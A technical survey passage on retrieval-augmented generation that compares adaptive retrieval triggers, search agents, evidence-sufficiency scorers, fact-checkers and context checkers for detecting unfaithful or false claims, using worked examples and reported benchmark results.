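Some pipelines search again when the model generates an uncertain token. Ordinary RAG searches once, using the user's question, which can fail when the question depends on a fact the pipeline hasn't found yet. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example "Why did the founder of Versus die?" A page about Versus may name the founder, but the cause of death is probably on another page, which the pipeline can't look for until it has the name. According to the tutorial *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), repeated searching improves both factual consistency and reasoning.

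Whether it also makes answers more faithful depends on where the errors come from. A pipeline that searches while it writes has three things to judge:

- **Need:** does the model lack a fact for the next sentence?
- **Sufficiency:** do the retrieved passages contain that fact?
- **Support:** does the finished sentence agree with the passages?

In the ultrasound example, the model probably did need a source for the dates, and the passage contained the right ones. The only problem was that the passage did not support the sentence the model wrote. Judging whether the model needed a source and whether the passage was sufficient would not have caught this error, even if both judgments were perfect.

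### Triggers based on uncertainty

Jiang and colleagues call their method FLARE, for Forward-Looking Active Retrieval. It works one sentence at a time.

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the draft goes into the answer.
3. If any token falls below $\theta$, software turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the improbable words or has a model write a question about them.
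4. The model rewrites the sentence with the new documents in its prompt, and the new version goes into the answer.

Let $x$ be the question, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $\hat{s}_t$ the draft and $D_t$ the documents that the search returns. The sentence that FLARE adds is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \geq \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}(D_t, x, y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

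Removing the improbable words helps keep the model's mistakes out of the search query. If the model drafts the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania," a search on the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university. "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" is a safer query because it leaves out the university's name.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on up to 500 questions per dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question needs facts from more than one step, FLARE's final answer exactly matched the reference 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", a single search reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell once FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences.

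Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, object that an uncertain token may not matter to the rest of the answer. DRAGIN gives each token $t_i$ the score

$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i.$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that token, and $a_{\max}(i)$ is the largest attention weight that any later token places on it. The factor $s_i$ is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. For example, a name with entropy 1.5 and maximum attention 0.5 scores 0.75, while an equally uncertain "the" scores 0. When a score passes the threshold, software cuts the text off at that token and runs a search using the earlier words to which the token gave the most attention. The model then continues from the cut with the new passages in its prompt.

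With Llama2-13b-chat on 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN gave an exact match for 30.4% of questions, compared with 24.5% for a single search and 22.4% for FLARE. But with the same model on IIRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a single search did slightly better than DRAGIN, at 19.6% compared with 18.5%.

FLARE and DRAGIN did worse on newer models. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two methods' released code on three sizes of OLMo-2 and two datasets. Both methods scored lower than a single search in all six combinations, and on HotpotQA DRAGIN also scored lower than no search at all. Settings chosen for older models may explain part of this. But one example in the paper shows a more basic problem, confident errors, which token probability also misses when used as a detector. A model named the wrong film director with low uncertainty, while DRAGIN measured high uncertainty at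 "II", a token from the question.

Min and colleagues use counts from the model's training data, instead of the model's uncertainty, to decide when to search for more text. Their pipeline searches if the names in the question are rare in a corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, or if two names that a sentence connects never occur near each other there. It beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 points on OLMo-2. As Min and colleagues acknowledge, these counts show whether two things appear together but not whether the sentence relates them correctly. For example, text about 3D ultrasounds presumably mentions weeks 20 and 32 often, so a sentence could connect them wrongly without triggering a search.

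### The ultrasound answer in FLARE

Suppose a pipeline runs FLARE on the ultrasound question. The model drafts a sentence from memory, recommending weeks 28 to 32 for the best pictures. If every token's probability reaches the threshold, FLARE adds the draft to the answer without a search, whatever the passage contains.

Suppose that the probability of "28" falls below the threshold. The software searches for the weeks that give the best 3D pictures and finds the passage from RAGTruth. The trigger has worked as intended, because a low-probability word led to a search that found the right range. The model then rewrites the sentence and produces the error that Niu and colleagues recorded, "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". FLARE accepts the new sentence because the second line of the formula places no condition on it.

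Applying the threshold again after the rewrite could still miss the false claim. The claim reuses the passage's words, so its tokens may all be probable.

Another search could help if it returned a page that mentioned only weeks 24 to 30, because the model would have less to confuse. But it could also return a clinic's page that offered appointments from week 26 to week 34, adding another range that the model could attach to the wrong purpose.

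### Self-RAG and its support grades

Self-RAG, from Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, does judge support. Its generator learns to write special tokens that record its judgments alongside the ordinary text. Before each sentence, one of these tokens indicates whether to search. If the pipeline searches, the model handles each retrieved passage separately:

1. It labels the passage relevant or irrelevant.
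2. It writes a candidate sentence using that passage.
3. It grades the sentence as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by the passage.
4. It rates the sentence's usefulness from 1 to 5.

The support score comes from the probabilities of the three grades:

$$s_{\text{support}} = \frac{P(\text{full}) + 0.5\,P(\text{partial})}{P(\text{full}) + P(\text{partial}) + P(\text{none})}.$$

The software adds this score to the relevance score, half the usefulness score and a term for the probability of the sentence, then keeps the best candidates. An operator can give support more weight. In tests on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers, doing so improved the citations but made the text less fluent.

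The grades helped Self-RAG cite passages that supported its claims. On ASQA, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.9% on citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages fully support the claims. Llama2-chat 13B with ordinary retrieval scored 19.8%, and ChatGPT with retrieval scored 65.1%. Self-RAG also relied less on memory. When it answered short factual questions correctly, the answer was missing from the retrieved passages only 2% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for the three other models tested.

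But a precision of 66.9% leaves many unsupported claims, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the citations do not always fully support the output. Self-RAG's grades also have the weaknesses of any model that judges support, because they originate with another language model. GPT-4 labelled a sample of sentences, a smaller critic model learned to reproduce those labels, and the generator learned from the critic's labels on about 150,000 examples. The critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5% of held-out support grades. The researchers compared GPT-4's support grades with their own on only 20 examples and agreed on 90%.

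Its selection rule is also a weakness, because it can choose a partially supported sentence if the other candidates are worse. A careful grader might give the ultrasound sentence that rating, because the passage does recommend those weeks for good pictures. Asai and colleagues describe a stricter setting that rejects sentences with no support, but a partially supported sentence would still pass.

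### Search agents

Newer systems leave more of the decisions about retrieval to the generator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Search-R1, which alternates between reasoning and searching until it writes an answer. Search-R1 learns when to search, what to search for and how many times through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

*SAAS* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers encourages an agent to search but provides no signal about whether a search was necessary. As training went on, the share of redundant search steps rose to about 50%. *AutoSearch* (2026) finds that methods that reward individual steps also do not account for excessive searching. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes both too much and too little searching as a mismatch between what the agent does and its internal belief about whether the evidence is sufficient.

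Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, bring back a signal much like FLARE's, but use it in training. They first measured how often a model's intermediate conclusions were right at each level of uncertainty, $U$, the mean negative log-likelihood of the conclusion. This gave them a curve $f$ that converts uncertainty into estimated reliability. The reward for a search is the change in reliability when the retrieved passages are in the prompt:

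$$\Delta R = f(U_{\text{with passages}}) - f(U_{\text{without passages}}).$$

For a step without a search, the reward is the estimated reliability minus a fixed reference value. The model therefore learns to continue without searching when the estimated reliability is high, and to make searches that increase it.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method answered an average of 69.3% of questions correctly over seven datasets, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier agent. It searched 20.9% less often than that agent on single-step questions and 6.6% more often on multi-step ones, which suggests that the trained model learned something about when it needs to search.

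However, the formula for $\Delta R$ also gives a search a positive score when the model misreads a passage and becomes surer of a false conclusion. Sun and colleagues also fitted $f$ on conclusions written without the current search's passages, then applied it to conclusions written with them. Soudani and colleagues found that even irrelevant documents can lower uncertainty. A separate reward for correct final answers should discourage misreadings that change the answer, but it can't penalize a misreading that leaves the answer unchanged.

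Dynamic retrieval still helps a lot with questions that need several facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Sun and colleagues' agent got 71.8% right, compared with 21.6% for the same base model with one search. Part of that gain comes from training, but one search often can't find all the facts. Better retrieval should also improve faithfulness when the model would otherwise fill a gap from memory. In the London election example, a further search could find a page that gives the year as 2016, so the true but unsupported detail would become supported.

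More searching doesn't reliably improve answers, though. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat did substantially worse with their built-in web search than with no retrieval, probably because the search returned noisy results. Unsupported sentences also persist in systems that search extensively. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three deep research systems, which coordinate several agents to search the web and write long reports with citations. The study used GPT-5 mini to compare sampled sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received. The model's labels exactly matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

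Agents that summarized or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarized all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62.0%. Some of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, and the agents used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra documents. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the agent that assembled the reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, in which it wrote something that the material the system already had didn't support.

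### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A search engine returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, illustrate this with a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, both passages are still relevant, but they don't contain enough evidence to answer the question.

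The researchers gave 12 open models 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Phi-4 had the lowest rate and a model with 135 million parameters had the highest, but larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of these questions, compared with 40.7% for Qwen3-14B. Some models also refused too many questions with sufficient evidence, up to 29.7% in the worst case. None of the 12 had more than 32 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for leading commercial models.

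Chen, Hua and Xiao propose RINSE, a scorer that processes the question and passages before generation begins. One component checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. Another searches for text that could serve as an answer. The third uses the hidden states of a small language model that processes several passages together. RINSE adjusts the three scores for the number of passages and adds them with equal weights.

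The test measured how often a method ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence for related questions, with 0.5 for chance.

| Method | Average score over six datasets |
|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence suffices | 0.784 |
| Self-RAG's relevance judgment | 0.746 |
| FLARE's confidence signal | 0.581 |

FLARE's signal did especially badly on questions about invented news events, scoring 0.503. The model can't have memorized those events, but its confidence hardly distinguished passages that contained the answer from those that didn't. RINSE scored 0.773 on the same questions.

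The table makes RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna look clearer than it is. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so it tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half. RINSE gives a graded score and seldom ties, but an operator has to choose a cutoff to use it, which turns its score into a yes or no too. RINSE's lead was also small on passages from real search engines, at 0.813 to 0.800.

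When RINSE used the cutoff to decide whether to call each of the 12 generators, the average rate of answering on insufficient evidence fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the rate of answering on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. A correct RINSE classification would not have blocked the ultrasound answer, because its passage was sufficient.

### How far models follow the passages they get

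Even when the prompt includes passages that contain enough information to answer a question, a model may answer from memory. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAG-Stress* with questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, then counted how often the model adopted that answer. For one question, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*.

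The models received either a strict instruction to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken, or a soft instruction that allowed them to prefer what they already knew. The table shows how often they adopted the wrong answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the edited words in the passage.

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
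| Seven models available through APIs, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Zhou and colleagues call these misleading rates, and lower is better for a user who wants the truth. But under the strict instruction, the wrong answer was the one faithful to the passage, and the API models gave it only about a fifth of the time. Supplying a passage and telling a model to follow it is therefore often not enough to make it do so. The table doesn't show exactly how often the models ignored the passage, because their other responses include some that kept the original answer, some that named both answers and some that gave a different one altogether.

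The search agents followed the edited passages most often. Their training may explain this, but they also differ from the other systems in ways the experiment didn't control for. Zhou and colleagues switched off live searching and supplied the passages themselves, so the results show how the agents used evidence, not how well they searched.

In a separate test of two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 questions, the strict instruction raised the rate at which the models adopted the false answer by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. It didn't clearly help them recover the right answer from unedited passages on questions they had first answered wrongly. When a model adopts an edited statement, its answer is faithful to the context but false, so catching the error requires another source.

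## Checking claims against outside sources

Most outside fact-checkers, which compare an answer with an encyclopedia or the web instead of the context, follow the same procedure:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score or warning for the whole answer.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. They worked with claims because whole sentences were too coarse: 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

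$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

This assumes that nobody could dispute whether $C$ supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that $C$ doesn't contradict itself. Human annotators gave InstructGPT an average score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. Some of Perplexity's errors were subtle, such as naming a baseball player his league's Pitcher of the Year when, according to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week.

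Min, Krishna and colleagues also automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the check came within two percentage points of the human average. This is weak evidence that it judges individual claims correctly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average. Labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would have given 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure, but would not have helped anyone find a particular false claim.

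SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), searches the web instead of Wikipedia. The original version used GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google for evidence, according to Bang and colleagues. Before searching, the model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and checks that it is relevant to the question. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that SAFE can need 13 calls to the model and the search engine for one claim.

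EAVer trains a single model to run the whole fact-checking procedure. The model groups claims about the same entity or event and rates its confidence in each claim. If the ratings are high for a whole group, it judges the claims from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short memo of the evidence, and uses the memo for every claim in the group. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 106.9 for SAFE.

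The table shows how often four systems accepted claims that were unsupported according to the reference labels. EAVer used its 8-billion-parameter model, and the others used GPT-4.1. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore resembles SAFE but extracts only verifiable claims.

| System | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore test set | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
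| FActScore | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| EAVer | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years, and the model can easily confuse them. A fact-checker can therefore misread its evidence just as a generator misreads its context.

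SAFE was instead too strict on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on sentences from research reports written by AI agents, and SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported sentences. The evidence was often spread across a paper, and checkers that rely on search snippets tend to reject a claim when they find nothing. SAFE's overall accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 83.4% for the researchers' own DeepFact-Eval, which summarizes whole documents and then queries them for details. PhD-level specialists working alone in their own fields judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly.

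### What a perfect fact-checker would get wrong

Even a fact-checker that splits every answer correctly, finds all the evidence there is and never misjudges it would get faithfulness wrong for two of the four combinations of support and truth. It would pass the date of the London election, which is true but unsupported, and flag a faithful report of the document that places the Olympics on Mars. Better searching can't correct these errors and would only make them more consistent.

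True but unsupported claims are easy to find in real RAG output. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a RAGTruth response that cites Passage 2 for making sesame milk by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing it with water. The annotator noted that this "might be correct" but that the passages don't directly give the method. A web search would probably confirm the recipe, and a fact-checker that relies on the search would then pass the sentence despite its false citation.

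The Mars case depends partly on how the software splits the answer into claims. "According to the document, the Games took place on Mars" accurately reports what the document says. If the software drops "According to the document" so that the claim can stand alone, the fact-checker will flag it. If the software keeps those words, the claim is about the document, and the fact-checker can't verify it on the web.

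The verdict on the ultrasound answer would depend on which pages the search returned. A clinic's page recommending weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures would make the claim look supported. A page recommending weeks 26 to 30 would get the claim flagged, but for a reason unrelated to the retrieved passage, which gives weeks 24 to 30.

### Documents that no outside source can check

Many companies use RAG because their documents aren't public. Suppose a staff handbook lets employees hired before 2024 carry over ten days of leave and everyone else five, and an assistant tells a new employee that the limit is ten. The web has pages about leave at other companies but nothing that could refute this answer. A fact-checker that rejects whatever it can't confirm will also reject correct answers about the handbook, while one that accepts whatever it can't refute will miss this error. The operator could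 add the handbook to the fact-checker's sources, but the fact-checker would then be comparing the answer with the context, as a context checker does.

Recent documents cause a similar problem. When a company publishes new prices in the morning, other sites may show the old ones all day, and a fact-checker that relies on those sites will flag a correct answer as wrong.

A fact-check can wrongly reject a conditional statement even if the subject is well known. For example, a hospital protocol might halve a drug's usual dose for patients with kidney disease. If the software drops that condition when it splits the answer into separate claims, it will search for the drug's dose, find the usual one, and reject an answer that was faithful to the protocol.

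Outside sources also have gaps on public subjects. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, ran FActScore on summaries of news articles, and its Wikipedia search found relevant knowledge for only 55.2% of the entities. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, gives fact-checking's need for reliable sources as one reason for work on models' internal layers.

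### How errors accumulate

Each stage of the procedure can fail, and a later stage often can't repair the damage. As an illustration, suppose that splitting is right for 95% of claims, the search for 85% and the final judgment for 90%. If the errors are independent, all three stages are right for

$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 0.73$$

of the claims. Errors in practice may well be related, since an obscure subject makes both searching and judging harder. But with these three rates, the share can't fall below 70% or rise above 85%, however the errors overlap. The share of correct verdicts could be somewhat higher, because a failed stage sometimes leads to the right verdict by luck. A checker that finds nothing about a false claim and rejects it for lack of evidence is one example.

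Splitting an answer into claims can remove the part that needs checking. The fault in the ultrasound answer is that it links a range of weeks to "the best pictures". Software might divide the sentence into "a 3D ultrasound can take place between weeks 20 and 32" and "timing affects the quality of the pictures", both of which the passage arguably supports. Splitting can also turn a correct sentence into less accurate claims. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an example to follow in which a correct sentence about photosynthesis becomes several claims, including that plants convert sunlight into glucose. A strict fact-checker could reject that claim because sunlight supplies the energy for making glucose, not the material.

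False alarms also add up over a long answer. Suppose a fact-checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, and warns the user if it flags any claim. A fully correct answer with ten claims then escapes a warning with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so four out of ten perfect answers get one. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged about 35 claims, and at that length only 17% of perfect answers would escape. To leave 95% of perfect ten-claim answers alone, the fact-checker would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of correct claims.

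An operator can avoid these warnings by averaging the verdicts, as FActScore does, but then a single error barely lowers the score. An answer with one false claim out of 35 would score 97%.

### Should a true addition count as a hallucination?

Fadeeva and colleagues reject the standard used so far, which counts passing a true but unsupported claim as an error. They argue that a correct statement isn't a hallucination even if it comes from outside the context, and that finding false claims matters more in RAG than finding unfaithful ones. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues make the related point that a claim in a research report can match its citation and still conflict with the scientific consensus, because the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

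Niu and colleagues took the stricter view in RAGTruth because models often get details wrong when working from memory, partly because their knowledge can be out of date. They tagged possibly true additions separately so that users of the data can apply a different rule.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) writes the factual standard as a formula. For an answer $a$ and a reference text $R$, where $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts the claim $c$,

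$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if, for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\; R \models \neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is verifiable and untrue}.$$

A value of 1 marks a hallucination, so a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference gets 0. The formula is useful only if the reference is correct. With the document that places the Olympics on Mars, it would label "Mars" a hallucination because it is untrue and "Paris" a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

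The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on whether claims are checked for support in the retrieved context or for truth. In the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from Llama 3B, the context didn't support 62.6% of the claims, but only 5.8% were false. Their prompt asked for equal numbers of claims from the context and from the model's own knowledge, so the gap would be smaller under an ordinary RAG prompt. Still, a detector built for faithfulness would have flagged more than half of the claims, most of which were true.

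### FRANQ

Fadeeva and colleagues' own detector, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true without searching for outside evidence. It treats supported and unsupported claims differently. If $F$ is the event that the context supports the claim $c$, then

$$P(c \text{ is true}) = P(F)\,P(c \text{ is true} \mid F) + \big(1 - P(F)\big)\,P(c \text{ is true} \mid \text{not } F).$$

This is an identity of probability theory, so any inaccuracy comes from the three estimates that go into it. For long answers, FRANQ uses the following:

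- **$P(F)$** comes from AlignScore, a trained model that compares two texts.
- **$P(c \text{ is true} \mid F)$** comes from the probability that the generator gives to the claim's tokens with the passages in the prompt.
- **$P(c \text{ is true} \mid \text{not } F)$** comes from the probability of the same tokens with the passages removed. Fadeeva and colleagues call this score Parametric Knowledge.

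For short answers, FRANQ replaces both token probabilities with measures of agreement between samples, using semantic entropy for supported claims.

FRANQ has to convert the probability of a string of tokens into the probability that a claim is true. It does this by fitting a curve to a few hundred labelled claims, requiring only that a higher score never lowers the estimated probability that the claim is true. The main version fits separate curves for supported and unsupported claims.

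One example resembles the ultrasound answer. A passage reported that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and a model called that period the best time to harvest them. The passage doesn't call it the best time, and AlignScore gave the claim 0.61. If, for illustration, the other two estimates were 0.90 and 0.80, FRANQ's result would be

$$0.61 \times 0.90 + 0.39 \times 0.80 \approx 0.86.$$

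FRANQ would probably pass the claim. That may be right if the advice is sound, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know what the passage recommended.

The main test used 76 questions, 44 of them from RAGTruth. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims. Random guessing would score 0.05 to 0.06, the approximate share of false claims.

| Generator | FRANQ, separate curves for supported and unsupported claims | FRANQ, curves fitted to all claims | Best other method |
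|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.102 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.112 |

The main version led for two generators and trailed for two. All the scores are low, and the Llama 8B test contained only about 25 false claims, so small differences mean little. On short answers, the main version had the best average for every generator, but its lead was sometimes very small, such as 0.631 to 0.629 for Llama 3B.

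A test of the separate scores gives clearer support for splitting the problem in two, because it shows that a detector tuned for one standard can do worse than chance on the other. Among Llama 3B's unsupported claims, Parametric Knowledge was the best score for telling true from false, with an AUROC of 0.667. When Fadeeva and colleagues used it to find unfaithful claims instead, its AUROC was 0.273, far below chance, probably because the claims a model can confidently produce without the passages often come from its memory. AlignScore showed the reverse pattern, with an AUROC of 0.856 for faithfulness and 0.477 for truth among the unsupported claims.

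Fadeeva and colleagues also tested FRANQ with false documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date or place, and gave the passages to Llama 3B to answer short questions. FRANQ scored 0.813, level with a classifier trained on the same three inputs and just ahead of Parametric Knowledge alone, at 0.801. AlignScore, which gives higher scores to claims that agree with the passages, came last at 0.659. But FRANQ did best in this test when it used Parametric Knowledge to score supported claims, and an operator would know to make that change only if they already suspected the documents.

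### How reliable the labels were

Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search as an outside fact-checker to label the long answers. People who checked a sample agreed with about 90% of its "true" labels but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" ones. If an operator had shown the "false" and "unverifiable" labels to users as warnings, most would have been wrong.

The researchers therefore rechecked by hand every claim that GPT-4o had labelled false or unverifiable. For Llama 3B, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. However, they did not recheck the "true" labels. Of 1,782 claims, 359 were rechecked and about 1,420 stayed "true". If 10% of those "true" labels were wrong, about 140 false or unverifiable claims were still labelled "true", more than the roughly 100 claims with a final label of "false". The 10% error rate comes from a small sample,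 so this estimate is rough, but it is another reason to discount small differences between FRANQ and competing methods.

### Judging support and truth together

A detector could avoid choosing between the standards by reporting on both. Qi and colleagues tested this with FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 news summaries in three groups of similar size. They left the first group correct, added a true description of a person, place or other entity to each summary in the second, and added a false one to each summary in the third. For example, a summary that mentions Belfast might call it a city of the United Kingdom, which is true but not stated in the article, or a city in America, which is false. The detector had to decide which group each summary belonged to.

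GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.461 across the three groups, compared with 0.319 for random guessing. Its best result, 0.501, came from searching the article first and then a knowledge base for whatever was missing. Pairing an older faithfulness checker with FActScore or a similar tool gave an F1 of only 0.344 to 0.386.

Many of the errors involved summaries that added true facts missing from the article. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors and found that in 19 it had judged an unfaithful summary to be faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the added fact came from the article. Searching the article first corrected 11 of those 19. So the knowledge that helps a model judge whether a claim is true can also cause it to miss that the source doesn't support the claim.

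Newer models may do better, and the inserted descriptions are more uniform than natural errors. FHSumBench also has no summaries that faithfully repeat a false article, because Qi and colleagues assumed the news was correct. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a detector would handle the Mars document properly.

### Which applications need which standard

Faithfulness should come first when the document itself has authority. A contract summary has to report the contract's terms, even if they are unusual, and a help desk has to report the company's actual refund policy. A tool that summarizes false rumors for journalists should also be faithful to its sources, because "correcting" a rumor would misreport it.

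When users consult documents to learn about the world, truth matters more than faithfulness to the documents. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give a banking example in which a model states that the Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25%, when it was 5.00% according to the latest central bank data. If the lower figure came from an old report in the context, a faithfulness check would pass it, and a customer could base a decision on the wrong rate. An outside fact-checker with access to the current data would catch the error.

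A medical reference tool needs both checks. A nurse who asks what the local guideline recommends needs a faithful answer and needs to know if the guideline is out of date. The tool should keep the two verdicts separate, because someone should reread the guideline if a dose is unsupported but replace it if the dose is outdated.

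## Comparing the answer with its context using a second model

A context checker compares the finished answer directly with the retrieved passages, so it doesn't have to infer support from the generator's confidence or from what the web contains. It needs only the answer's text from the generator. The comparison is the difficult part, and the main kinds of checker make it in very different ways.

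| Checker | What it takes in | What it computes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The answer and each passage, separately | The angle between two lists of numbers, one per text | A similarity score |
| Entailment model | A claim, sentence or whole answer, together with a piece of the context | The probability that the context supports it | A score or label |
| Span detector | The whole context and the whole answer | A label for each token, or a list of unsupported phrases | The suspect words |
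| LLM judge | A prompt with the context, the answer and instructions | Next-token probabilities, like any language model | A verdict, sometimes with reasons or quotations |

### Similarity and overlap

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Detectors usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

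$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

An answer looks suspicious if its cosine similarity with even the closest passage is low. But the model embeds each text separately, so it never compares a detail of the answer with a detail of the passage. The ultrasound answer gives weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for pictures, while its passage gives weeks 24 to 30. Both texts are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, and correcting the two numbers would probably change the answer's embedding very little.

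A detector can instead look up the answer's names and numbers in the context. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this for each name, number or phrase $s$ in the answer and the piece of evidence $e$ that matches it best. They look for the words of $s$ in $e$, compare the embeddings of the two, and measure the overlap between the sets of numbers in each, $N(s)$ and $N(e)$:

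$$\mathrm{Con}(s,e) = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e)|}.$$

If we ignore the 3 in "3D", the answer contains {20, 32} and the passage's whole ultrasound sentence contains {20, 24, 30, 32}. The formula gives an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. A correct answer containing {24, 30} would also score 0.5, so no threshold could separate the incorrect answer from the correct one.

Jia and colleagues try to rule out accidental matches by recomputing the scores after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence or the punctuation. None of these changes affects which range of weeks goes with which kind of picture. The scores then provide training labels for a language model, which learns to mark unsupported names and numbers. With three base models, this detector had an AUROC of 0.817 to 0.879 on RAGTruth, 0.024 to 0.033 above the best of 11 other methods. Matching details is therefore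 useful, since many hallucinated details are nowhere in the context. It can also catch errors that more capable checkers miss. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a case in which a judge missed the added words "which killed 224 people", a figure that wasn't in the source.

### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how many false alarms similarity scores raise when they have to catch nearly every hallucination. The detector averaged three scores: the embedding distance between the answer and the closest passage, the weakest entailment score of any sentence, and the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the passages. Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that controls how often a detector misses:

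1. Score $n$ answers that are known hallucinations, with higher scores for more suspicious answers.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of hallucinations that the detector may miss, and use the score in position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil$ as the threshold.
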